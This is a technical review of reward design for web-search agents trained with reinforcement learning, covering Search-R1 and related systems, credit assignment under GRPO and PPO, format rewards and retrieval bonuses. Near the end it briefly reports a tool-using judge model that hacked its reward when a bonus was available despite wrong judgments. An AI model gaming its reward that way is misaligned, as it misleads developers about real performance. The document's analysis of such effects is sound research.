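# Reward design for web-search agents trained with trajectory-level reinforcement learning

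## How a search agent learns from one score per attempt

A web-search agent is a language model that answers a question by reasoning, querying a search engine and reading the results, repeating these steps until it is ready to answer. Since early 2025, many research groups have trained such agents by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a question, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Each attempt usually gets a single score at the end, which usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The agent has to learn the rest from that score, including what to search for, which results to trust and when to stop.

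### The loop, turn by turn

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes one attempt by its agent, whose training rewarded only a correct final answer. The agent was asked for the birth city and state of the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious.

The agent reasons that it must first identify the singer, and searches for the fragrance. The search engine returns a Wikipedia passage that names Britney Spears. The agent then searches for Spears's birthplace and gets a passage that gives it as McComb, Mississippi. It now has the answer, but it searches once more for McComb's location and reads that McComb is a city in Mississippi before answering. A comparison model that had learned to reason without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

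Each cycle of reasoning, tool call and result is a turn. The complete record from the prompt to the final answer is a trajectory, or rollout. The policy is the model, seen as a rule for choosing the next output. The model writes its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it writes the marker that closes a query, the surrounding software pauses it, runs the search, adds the top passages to the text and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model marks an answer or reaches its limit. Jin and colleagues allowed four actions. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed ten turns and added a tool for reading whole web pages.

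The perfume question is a multi-hop question: its answer combines facts that the agent has to find separately, and here the second query needs a name that only the first result supplies. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, point out that no number of one-search attempts makes up for a missing second search on such a question. (A model that happens to remember the singer can skip a hop, of course. What a model can recall without searching is its parametric knowledge.)

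### Search agents before 2025

Researchers trained language models to use search engines before this recipe existed. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser connected to Bing, with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting. They recorded about 6,000 sessions of people answering questions in this browser and trained the model to imitate them. They also had people compare about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer.

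In 2021, Nakano and colleagues then ran RL against the reward model, which scored each attempt once, at the end. Judges preferred the RL model's answers to the pure imitator's only 58% of the time. When the team instead sampled 64 answers from the imitator and kept the one the reward model ranked highest, the figure was 68%, and the best WebGPT system used no RL. During RL training, the team followed every full attempt with 15 extra attempts that only wrote an answer, using the references the agent had just collected. They did this because the answering phase explained slightly more of the variation in score than the browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps. The extra attempts roughly doubled the efficiency of training.

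*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most search agents between WebGPT and 2025 relied on prompting or imitation. In the prompting systems, a person wrote the workflow, for example search, draft, criticise the draft, search again. In the imitation systems, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model on example trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists three problems with imitation on long searches: the model copies one particular way of breaking a question down, never practises recovering from its own mistakes, and learns nothing from failed searches. RL also needs less data, since a question, a reference answer and a reliable way of comparing answers are enough. Many pipelines still start with a short SFT phase to teach the model the format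 of a tool call.

### What a reward measures, and which tokens its signal reaches

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The simplest is exact match (EM), which is 1 if the answer equals the reference after minor normalisation and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for words the answer shares with the reference. A process reward depends on the agent's steps before it answers, such as whether a search returned a passage containing the answer or whether the agent sent the same query twice.

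Designers choose which tokens a reward signal reaches separately from what the reward measures. In trajectory-level RL, one score for the whole trajectory is used to update every turn in it. Outcome rewards are often applied this way, but neither choice implies the other. Suppose a designer adds 0.2 to the score whenever at least one search in the attempt returned the right passage. This is a process reward, but if the 0.2 goes into the trajectory's total, it reinforces every token of the attempt, including the queries that found nothing. A method can also start from final correctness alone and give each search its own share of the reward, by estimating how much that search raised the chance of success. IGPO and CARL are two such methods.

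Credit assignment is the problem of working out which turns helped or hurt the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, defines an action's credit as the difference in average reward between taking that action and taking a different one in the same situation, with the agent continuing as it normally would in both cases. The credit depends on which alternative is used and how the agent continues, so a search has no single true credit. Trajectory-level RL doesn't make this comparison for individual turns.

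### Eight attempts at one question

The most common training algorithm for these agents is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It has the policy attempt the same question several times and scores each attempt against the others. The advantage of attempt *i*, meaning how much better than expected it did, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

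If two of eight attempts at the perfume question are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by *n* − 1 when computing the standard deviation would give +1.62 and −0.54.) The update raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, within limits on how far one update can go. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as *Self-Credit* (2026) notes in describing the standard method.

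If the printed Search-R1 attempt is one of the two correct ones in this group, its search for Spears's birthplace gets +1.73, and so does its search for the location of McComb, which added nothing. One of the six wrong attempts could have run the same two useful searches, read the right passage and answered just "McComb". Exact match would give it 0 because the state is missing, and both of its good searches would get −0.58.

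Longer attempts make this worse. Zhang estimates that typical agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and notes that one bad tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *TRACE* (2026) and *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) both start from this problem, and the latter notes that the errors occur in both successful and failed attempts.

When all eight attempts in a group get the same score, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That chance is about 90% when *p* is 25%, but only 18% when *p* is 2.5%. Wan and colleagues found that a considerable share of their training questions produced only uniform groups. They drew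 256 attempts at each question and kept the questions with success rates between 2.5% and 50%, or between 2.5% and 10% for their harder dataset. The agent trained on the cleaned and filtered set scored higher.

### Why averaging can still sort good searches from bad

Despite this misplaced praise and blame, the method works because the errors partly cancel over many attempts.

Suppose that, after reading the passage on Curious, the policy sends one of two queries equally often. One asks for Spears's birthplace and leads to a correct answer 40% of the time. The other asks about Elizabeth Arden, the company that sells the perfume, and leads to a correct answer 10% of the time. (The figures are invented.) Over 1,000 attempts, the mean reward is 0.25. Without division by the standard deviation, a correct attempt counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The birthplace query appears in 200 correct attempts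 and 300 wrong ones, totalling 200 × 0.75 − 300 × 0.25 = +75. The Elizabeth Arden query appears in 50 correct attempts and 450 wrong ones, totalling −75. The update therefore makes the birthplace query more likely, even though it penalised that query 300 times and rewarded the worse one 50 times.

In general, an action becomes more probable if attempts that take it succeed more often than attempts that do something else at the same point. Wan and colleagues show formally that, even with one advantage for the whole trajectory, the RLOO update is an unbiased estimate of the direction that most increases expected reward. RLOO is a close relative of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO departs slightly from this estimate because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the agent nearly always gets right or nearly always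 gets wrong, and dividing by length shrinks the update for long attempts. The team saw no clear difference in performance between GRPO and a variant without either division.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average, but real training runs have limited samples. If four attempts in a group of eight use each query, the success rates above leave the birthplace query no better off than its rival in about 27% of groups. More turns make the credit for each decision noisier, because more decisions share one score. Averaging over more attempts also doesn't remove searches that are useless but harmless. If looking up McComb's location neither helps nor hurts the final answer, attempts with that search succeed exactly as often as attempts without it, so the expected update to its probability is zero. Credit also depends on what the agent does after a query, so an excellent query receives little credit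 if the policy cannot yet use the results.

### What PPO's critic changes

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older algorithm that WebGPT used, usually trains a second model, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the expected reward from any point in a trajectory, so a token's advantage depends on its position in the attempt.

Jin and colleagues ran PPO with its two discounting parameters, λ and γ, both set to 1. With a single reward at the end, and ignoring any penalty terms, the advantage at each point is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point. Suppose the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.25 before the first query, 0.6 once the agent has read the name Britney Spears, and 0.9 once it has read the birthplace. If the answer is correct, the first query gets an advantage of +0.75, the birthplace query +0.4 and the unnecessary third search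 only +0.1. If the answer is wrong, the first query gets −0.25 and everything after the birthplace passage gets −0.9, so the steps nearest the mistake get most of the blame. With λ below 1, the advantage would also depend on how the estimate changes between steps, so the first query, which raised it from 0.25 to 0.6, could get credit even in a failed attempt.

PPO can assign different credit to different turns using only an outcome reward, but how well it does so depends on how accurately its critic predicts success, and the critic has to learn that from the same scarce final scores. The critic also takes up memory, which is much of why GRPO is popular. According to Li and colleagues, studies that ran both generally find that GRPO needs fewer updates, that PPO is more stable on long and noisy tasks, and that the final quality is often similar.

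### Text the agent did not write

A search trajectory contains long stretches of text returned by the search engine. If the update treated this text like the tokens the agent generated, a correct attempt at the perfume question would train the model to produce the Wikipedia article on Britney Spears, and a wrong attempt would train it to avoid producing it. Neither change would be related to a decision the agent made.

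The remedy is to mask the retrieved tokens. Jin and colleagues multiply each token's term in the training objective by 1 if the policy wrote the token and by 0 if the search engine supplied it. They do the same in the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model. The retrieved passages stay in the context, so they still shape what the agent writes next. Li and colleagues treat masking as part of the standard pipeline for these agents.

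### Eliciting and discovering

A reward may make an agent search better by eliciting good behaviour (making the model do more often what it already does sometimes) or by discovering it (producing behaviour the model did not show before). Designers need to know which of these a reward can do. If training only elicits, an agent will never cross-check its sources unless the starting model sometimes does, and improving the starting model may help more than improving the reward.

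The usual way to test whether RL teaches a model new abilities or only elicits existing ones is to compare pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one of *k* attempts, before and after training. If RL only elicits, the trained model should lead at *k* = 1 and the starting model should catch up as *k* grows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the starting models even overtook the trained ones at large *k*. A lead that persists or widens suggests that RL has taught the model something new. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that the lead widens, at up to 512 attempts, when the starting model already has the component skills, and that the two models' scores converge when it does not.

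There is less evidence for search agents. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent trained from GLM 4.5 Air did better with its best of two attempts than the starting model did with its best of sixteen, and takes this as a sign of new capability. But sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that the starting model already had the ability. A model that fails all sixteen attempts at a question could still have a true success rate as high as 17%, at 95% confidence, and training that raised that rate to 50% would be eliciting an ability the model already had.

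Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and an exact-match reward on 200 questions, then tested it on 100 two-hop questions of the perfume type, with 64 attempts at each. The starting model solved 77 at least once and the trained one 81, with five questions gained and one lost. They call this an expansion of capability, but the evidence seems fragile. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed questions would split at least this unevenly about one time in five. On the mathematics problems they included as a control, where they expected no effect, three questions were gained and three lost. They also say that RL shifted weight among strategies the starting model already had, which this report calls eliciting.

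Evidence of discovery would be stronger if it covered the behaviour as well as the score. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) starts with families of problems on which the base model's pass@k is zero and reports a sudden jump to mastery after training that moves from partial-credit to all-or-nothing rewards. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) records the training checkpoint at which each new shortcut first appears and then counts its reuse. For a search agent, the equivalent evidence would be a habit that is absent from a large, stated number of the starting model's trajectories, appears during training and then recurs.

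In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works, but the agent should switch to another after the familiar one fails twice. A group of attempts can teach the switch only if at least one attempt makes it and wins. When the training corpus showed the switch in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL made it rarer. With four to eight times the training budget at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it. A run had even odds of learning the switch when about 35 of its groups were expected to include a winning attempt that used it, though this threshold is specific to these puzzles and this training recipe. An apparent inability to discover a behaviour can therefore be a shortage of attempts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from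 Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes amplifying rare but reachable behaviour from discovering new behaviour.

One of the puzzle runs blurs the boundary between discovering a new behavior and reinforcing a rare one. The model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle, yet its probability of switching to it there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned the general habit of switching on other obstacles. The action was new on that obstacle, but the model had occasionally switched tools all along.

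## Search-R1: rewarding only a correct final answer

Search-R1, released in March 2025, tests the simplest version of this approach. Jin and colleagues were unsure whether a score for the final answer was enough to teach a model sensible search habits, so they built a system that relied on little else.

### Prompt, loop and reward

The prompt is one paragraph describing a format. The model must reason between "think" tags every time it gets new information. If it lacks some knowledge, it can write a query between "search" tags, any number of times. It puts the final answer between "answer" tags, without explanation. Jin and colleagues left out any instruction to reflect or follow a particular strategy because they wanted to observe what the model would learn during RL.

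Each search returns three passages. If the model stops without closing a search tag or an answer tag, the software appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model continues. This uses one of the model's four actions, a limit that the prompt does not mention. Because the inserted text is in the first person, someone reading the transcripts could mistake it for the model correcting itself.

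The reward is

r = EM(predicted answer, reference answer)

and nothing else. Jin and colleagues gave no reward for correct format because their trained models kept to the format anyway. They also avoided a learned reward model, citing its cost and the sensitivity of large-scale RL to the form of the reward. Format still counts indirectly, since the software has to find an answer before it can compare it with the reference. (Later studies added format terms, partial credit and retrieval bonuses to this reward.)

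The agent uses a text retriever to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so it never encounters dead links, advertisements or pages that contradict recently published ones. The training questions come from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B), using both the base versions, which have only learned to continue text, and the instruct versions, which have been further trained to follow instructions. Each run took 500 training steps on one machine with eight GPUs.

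### What the 41% measures

Jin and colleagues tested the agents on seven question sets. NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA consist mostly of questions that one search can answer. The other four are multi-hop: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a set of 125 handwritten questions. The training data came only from NQ and HotpotQA.

The most important baseline was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searched once, using the question as the query, and put the retrieved passages in the model's prompt. Other baselines answered from memory, were prompted to search repeatedly, or were trained with SFT. The R1 baseline was trained with the same kind of RL as Search-R1 but had no search engine.

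In the latest version of the paper, Search-R1 averages 43.1% exact match at 7B, compared with 30.4% for RAG, a relative gain of 41%. At 3B, it averages 32.5% compared with 27.0%, a relative gain of 20%. The Search-R1 scores are from the better starting model at each size, which was the base version at 7B and the instruct version at 3B.

Part of this gain may come from learning how to word an answer. Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form, and Search-R1 had 500 training steps in which to learn the right form, while the RAG model had none. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu et al., 2025) compared the 7B Search-R1 agent with a RAG baseline again, on samples of up to 512 questions per dataset, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The table shows both the original results and these newer ones, in per cent.

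| Test set | RAG, exact match | Search-R1, exact match | RAG, judge | Search-R1, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 34.9 | 48.0 | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| PopQA | 39.2 | 45.7 | 48.8 | 47.0 |
| HotpotQA | 29.9 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 63.0 |
| 2Wiki | 23.5 | 38.2 | 24.8 | 47.9 |
| MuSiQue | 5.8 | 19.6 | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Bamboogle | 20.8 | 43.2 | 27.2 | 57.6 |

When the judge scores the answers, Search-R1's advantage over RAG disappears on the three single-search sets, where both average about 61%. It remains large on the four multi-hop sets, where Search-R1 averages 49% and RAG 26%. The two comparisons differ in more than the scoring, because the second RAG baseline also reasons step by step, but the pattern makes sense, since a second query should help with multi-hop questions. This seems to me the best evidence that training with the exact-match reward, without any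 example trajectories, taught the model something about searching.

It is harder to say how much of the multi-hop gain comes from choosing searches. At 7B, the R1 baseline, which never searched, reached 27.6%, while the untrained model answering directly reached 18.1%, so RL helped even without retrieval. Jin and colleagues did not train a model with the same reward on one fixed retrieval per question. That baseline would have shown how much of the gain came from learning to search rather than from learning to read passages and phrase answers.

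Search-R1's advantage over RAG grows with model size. At 14B parameters, Search-R1 scored 47.9% and RAG scored 28.1%. The strongest baseline at that size, however, was R1 without search, which scored 35.7%.

### Masking, length and the number of searches

Masking the retrieved text, so that the update ignores words the agent did not write, raised scores substantially. Without masking, the 7B base model's average fell from 43.1% to 34.3%, only about four points above RAG. At 3B, the average fell from 30.3% to 26.2%. Jin and colleagues call the benefit consistent, but at 3B the unmasked model did slightly better on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Both versions scored so low on those two benchmarks that the difference means little.

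The choice of algorithm had an effect of similar size. The 7B base model scored 35.0% when trained with GRPO instead of PPO, and its reward collapsed late in training. The 7B instruct model, however, did slightly better with GRPO. Retrieving five passages per query gave a lower score than retrieving three (40.0% vs. 43.1%), perhaps because the extra passages were mostly noise. Jin and colleagues report one score per setting and no variation across repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

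During the first 100 steps of the 7B base run, responses became much shorter as the model dropped filler, and the reward rose slightly. After that, response length, reward and the number of searches all rose. The increase in length doesn't show that the model reasoned for longer, because Jin and colleagues count retrieved passages as part of the response, and each extra search can add as many as 500 tokens.

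By later standards these are short attempts. *OpenResearcher* (2026) puts Search-R1's trajectories at two to five turns, far below what realistic research tasks demand.

### Three systems from the same spring

Other groups were training similar agents at the same time, with slightly different rewards.

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits training into two stages. The first, which used only 350 questions, gives 0.5 for searching at least once, whether or not the query is useful, and 0.5 for correct format, regardless of the answer. The second, which used 8,148 questions, gives the token F1 of the answer, minus 2 if the format is wrong. Song and colleagues describe the method as outcome-based and free of process rewards, but the reward for searching is a process reward in the sense used here, because it depends on what the agent did before answering.

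*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model in one stage. The reward is the token F1 whenever that is above zero. If F1 is zero, the attempt gets 0.1 for correct format and 0 otherwise. The 0.1 gives the model something to learn from early in training, when it rarely answers correctly. But it also means that a rambling answer with an F1 of 0.05 scores less than a correctly formatted answer that is completely wrong.

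Zheng and colleagues gave −1 for incorrect format and the token F1 otherwise.

The table below applies the four formulas to the perfume question, whose reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi". The answer "McComb" shares one word with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.67. In the rows with broken format, the answer is still readable and the formatting mistake is elsewhere in the attempt.

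| Answer and format | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher, stage 2 | ReSearch | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "McComb, Mississippi", correct format | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "McComb", correct format | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "Houston", correct format | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "McComb, Mississippi", broken format | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| "Houston", broken format | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

R1-Searcher and DeepResearcher score a perfect answer in a badly formatted attempt below a wrong answer in a correctly formatted one. The other two still give the perfect answer its full score.

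All three systems improved on prompted baselines. Chen and colleagues trained only on MuSiQue, but their 7B instruct model reached 47.6% exact match on 2Wiki, compared with 27.9% for the best baseline. Song and colleagues' 7B model scored 75.0% on HotpotQA, as graded by a judge model, compared with 50.6% for the best GPT-4o-mini system in their comparison. On the two datasets outside its training data, the scores were nearly equal, at 54.4% each on Bamboogle and 31.4% to 30.2% on MuSiQue.

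These scores are not enough to rank the rewards, because the four systems also differ in training questions, retrievers, prompts and algorithms. Any of these could affect the scores more than the choice between exact match and F1.

### Training on the live web

DeepResearcher's main novelty was its environment. Its agent sent queries to a live search engine and chose which pages to open, and a second model read those pages piece by piece and returned the relevant parts. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 256 questions, for a total of 4,096 attempts. To handle this volume, Zheng and colleagues ran a cluster of 50 servers, retried requests that websites blocked, and reused the results of identical queries for up to a week.

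They also took more care than the other teams to make the agent depend on searching. Before training, they had the starting model answer every candidate question ten times without a search tool, and they removed any question it got right even once. This left 80,000 questions, three quarters of them multi-hop. The filter matters when only the answer is rewarded, because a model that recalls the answer gets full reward whatever it searched for. In one of Search-R1's published examples of success, the agent had to decide which of two men was older. The passages shown did not include the younger man's birth date, but the agent wrote one down anyway and answered correctly.

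DeepResearcher scored higher than Search-R1 and R1-Searcher on all seven test sets under the judge model, but this comparison is too weak to support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that training on the real web is "a fundamental requirement" for robust research agents. DeepResearcher's largest lead over Search-R1 was on 2Wiki (66.6% against 47.9%), but it had trained on 2Wiki questions and Search-R1 had not. R1-Searcher, which also trained on 2Wiki questions, scored 65.8%.

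The widely quoted lead of 7.2 points over earlier RL agents is the gap to R1-Searcher on Bamboogle, or 91 correct answers against 82. Some Bamboogle answers are not on Wikipedia, and R1-Searcher searched only Wikipedia, even when it used a web search engine. A fair test would train the same model on the same questions twice, once with the live web and once with a fixed collection of text.

A year later, *LiteResearcher* (2026) argues nearly the opposite. It calls the noise and instability of the real web the main obstacle to scaling up RL for research agents, and it trains them in a simulated web isolated from the real one.

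### The evidence for reflection, planning and checking

Three of the teams report that RL produced good research habits that no one had rewarded directly. These claims rest on selected transcripts.

In the perfume question, the agent searched for McComb's location after it already had the answer. Jin and colleagues call this self-verification, but the agent may simply have failed to recognize that it already had the answer. Right after reading that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, it wrote that it needed to find out which city and state that is.

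Chen and colleagues print one attempt from the training of their 32B instruct model. The task was to name the winner of the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. The first search returned a different Martín Ramírez, so the model wrote "I made a mistake", added "political party" to the query and tried again. This is a reasonable example of reflection, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, their prompt never asks for. In the next turn, however, the model concludes that Pech belongs to Mexico's Labor Party, although the printed extracts do not mention him. It then looks up the Mexican election and answers correctly. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, it reinforces this lucky guess as much as the earlier correction.

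Zheng and colleagues show four transcripts, each with a different behaviour. In one, the agent makes a plan and adjusts it. In another, it finds the right answer with its first tool call and keeps searching to confirm it. In a third, it rewords a query after a poor result, and in the last, it declines to answer because it has not found the information.

A selected transcript shows only that a behaviour occurred once. Zheng and colleagues tested their agent on 3,197 questions, so a behaviour present in 1% of attempts would appear about 32 times, enough to choose an example from. None of the three teams counts how often its agent reflected or cross-checked, or shows the untrained model's attempt at the same question.

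All three do count searches, and the averages rise during training. But the counts don't distinguish good searches from bad ones. In one of the failures printed in Search-R1, the question is about a book that grew out of the article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" and was a finalist for an award. The agent sent almost the same query three times, learned nothing new, and then named an award that none of the printed passages connects with the book.

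### Were these behaviours new?

Even reliable counts would leave open whether RL discovered these habits or elicited them. Several details favour eliciting.

The prompts called for some of the behaviours. DeepResearcher's prompt instructs the model to "first think about the research plan or what to search next", so a model that begins an attempt with a plan is following instructions. The description of its search tool recommends searching again when the last result was not relevant, which is very close to the behaviour that Zheng and colleagues present as reflection. The prompt that Song and colleagues used for their base model requires each query to cover a single fact, which largely amounts to breaking up a multi-hop question. Search-R1's prompt prescribes less, but it introduces the search engine and requires reasoning after every result.

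DeepResearcher's honesty is different because the reward discourages it. A refusal shares no words with the reference answer, so it scores 0, the same as a wrong guess, while any guess might score more. If the agent still declined to answer sometimes, it most likely kept that habit from the instruct model it was trained from. Zheng and colleagues note that the usual metrics don't reward this honesty.

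The starting models also had some skill at the whole task. They had learned from enormous amounts of text, much of it presumably about looking things up and correcting mistakes. To choose their training questions, Song and colleagues gave a 7B instruct model a retriever and counted how many attempts it needed to answer each one. Many of the questions they kept took between 10 and 20 attempts, so the model could sometimes produce a successful search trajectory for them before any RL. Similarly, DeepResearcher's F1 was already about 0.375 at the start of training and rose to about 0.55.

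Search-R1's own results also suggest that what a model learned from the reward depended on what it could do beforehand. The 3B base and instruct models were trained with the same reward and questions. On Bamboogle, the trained base model got 11 of 125 questions right, barely more than RAG's 10, while the trained instruct model got 33. The base model had improved on one-search questions but apparently had not learned to chain searches. Switching to GRPO narrowed the gap but did not close it. At 7B, however, the base model did better than the instruct model.

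Zhai and colleagues used a model and reward close to Search-R1's and examined more directly what RL changed. They found that it mostly improved how the agent used the information it retrieved and had little effect on what it searched for. Better queries may have had little room to help, because retrieval was easy: each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which were needed. They also trained a copy of the model to imitate correct trajectories for the same 200 questions. On the two-hop test, the untrained model solved 77 questions. RL raised that number slightly, while imitation lowered it to 73. So an outcome reward can do better than demonstrations even if it only strengthens strategies the model already had.

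The 2025 papers don't compare behaviour before and after RL on a fixed set of tasks. Later researchers made this comparison for search agents, and *OpenForgeRL* (2026) makes it for general tool-using agents, using 100 trajectories from a model after SFT and 100 from the same model after further RL. RL made the model more likely to recover from a failed command and to check its own work by reading it back. Recovery from errors was still its weakest ability after training, and *OpenForgeRL* suggests that RL alone may not be enough to teach it.

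## Two studies of Search-R1's reward: format, partial credit and retrieval bonuses

Search-R1 and its contemporaries differ in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of any one reward term. Two later teams kept Search-R1's setup and changed the reward piece by piece.

The first study, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), has the same lead author as Search-R1. It added two terms to the exact-match reward. One rewards correct format, with weight λ_f, and the other rewards retrieving a passage that contains the reference answer, with weight λ_r. The last two columns use the weights the team settled on.

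| Answer | Format | Reference answer retrieved? | Reward | At 3B | At 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Either | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Broken | Either | 1 − λ_f | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Correct | Yes | λ_f + λ_r | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Correct | No | λ_f | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | Broken | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The format reward mostly helped base models

Without the retrieval term, the table reduces to a weighted average:

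r = (1 − λ_f) × EM + λ_f × F

where F is 1 if the format is correct and 0 otherwise. Above a weight of 0.5, a wrong answer in the correct format scores more than a correct answer in a broken one. Jin and colleagues tried weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Higher weights made the training reward rise faster, but too high a weight lowered the final score.

A short program checks that the agent reasons first, then either searches or answers, and reasons again after each search result. Any text outside the tags breaks the format. The program does not require a search, so an agent that reasons once and answers from memory gets the full format reward.

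The table shows average exact match (%) over the seven test sets, with the answer reward alone and with the format reward added.

| Starting model | PPO, answer only | PPO, with format | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| 3B instruct | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| 7B instruct | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
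| 14B base | 47.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| 14B instruct | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

The format reward improved final performance in 8 of these 12 comparisons, although Jin and colleagues write that it "consistently improves final model performance". Three base-model runs (3B with either algorithm and 7B with GRPO) gained between 7 and 9 points each. The other nine changed by 0.2 points on average.

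With GRPO, the format reward stops mattering once the agent has learned the format. If every attempt in a group has correct format, each reward is λ_f plus (1 − λ_f) times the exact-match score. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier, so the advantages are the same as with exact match alone. Instruct models presumably follow the format from early on, so they have less to gain from the format reward. This fits the results at 3B and 7B, but not the 14B instruct model's gains of more than two points.

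In the original experiments, the 3B base model had apparently not learned to chain searches. With PPO and the format reward, its score rose by about 2 points on each single-search set but by 9 to 24 points on the multi-hop sets, including from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle. The agent got no extra reward simply for making a second search. Perhaps rewarding a correct cycle of reasoning and searching kept that cycle common enough for the answer reward to reinforce it.

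The size of the gains is somewhat uncertain. At 3B and 7B, the answer-only scores are identical to those in the original paper. Training lasted 500 steps in that paper, but the runs with a format reward could last 600. Jin and colleagues also picked the best of four format weights for each model size, while the answer-only runs had no format weight to tune.

Even with a format reward, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model specialised in reasoning, reached only 34.4% with PPO and 10.0% with GRPO, compared with 43.4% and 42.0% for the general-purpose base model of the same size. The reasoning model made few search calls early in training, so there were few successful searches to reinforce. This is what one would expect if the reward strengthens existing behaviour more than it teaches new behaviour.

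### A bonus for finding the answer but not giving it

The retrieval term adds 0.1 when the answer is wrong, the format is correct and the reference answer appears as a string in a retrieved passage. It would have raised the reward for the attempt at the perfume question that found the right passage but answered only "McComb".

Jin and colleagues tested the retrieval bonus by adding it to the format reward when training base models. At 3B, average exact match fell from 38.9% to 34.0% with PPO and hardly changed with GRPO (38.2% to 38.5%). At 7B, it fell by 1.5 points with PPO and 1.0 with GRPO. A weight of 0.1 was the best of the three they tried, and larger weights hurt performance more.

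They suggest that the bonus was unnecessary because the answer reward already teaches good queries, since an agent that retrieves the right passage is more likely to answer correctly. This would explain a bonus with no effect, but not the loss of almost five points at 3B. They suggest that loss may have occurred because string matching constrained the searches too much and pulled the agent away from what it would have learned from the answer reward.

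String matching is a crude test of a search. The first query in the perfume question has to find the name Britney Spears, and a passage can do that without mentioning McComb, so a useful search can fail the test. When a question asks which of two men was older, the answer is already in the question, so almost any passage about the right man counts as a success. The bonus also reduces the incentive to read carefully. Once a 3B agent has retrieved the answer, a correct response earns 0.7 more reward than a wrong one, compared with 0.8 without the bonus.

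This result is weak evidence about crediting individual searches, because the 0.1 goes into the score for the whole attempt. *CuSearch* (2026) nonetheless cites the result as its reason for omitting a retrieval reward. Its reward weights token F1 at 0.8 and correct format at 0.2.

The condition attached to a bonus may matter as much as its size. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that learns to judge long answers using tools and earns a bonus for good tool use only when its final judgment is correct. Without the bonus, the model avoided the tools and guessed. When it could earn the bonus despite a wrong judgment, it hacked the reward. By contrast, Jin and colleagues gave a bonus only when the answer was wrong.

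### Training with a useless search engine

Jin and colleagues also trained the 7B base model with each of four search engines. The resulting agents averaged 24.1% with an engine that returned random passages and 35.2% with BM25, which matches keywords. With E5, which compares the meanings of queries and passages, they averaged 37.9% using approximate search and 43.0% using exact search.

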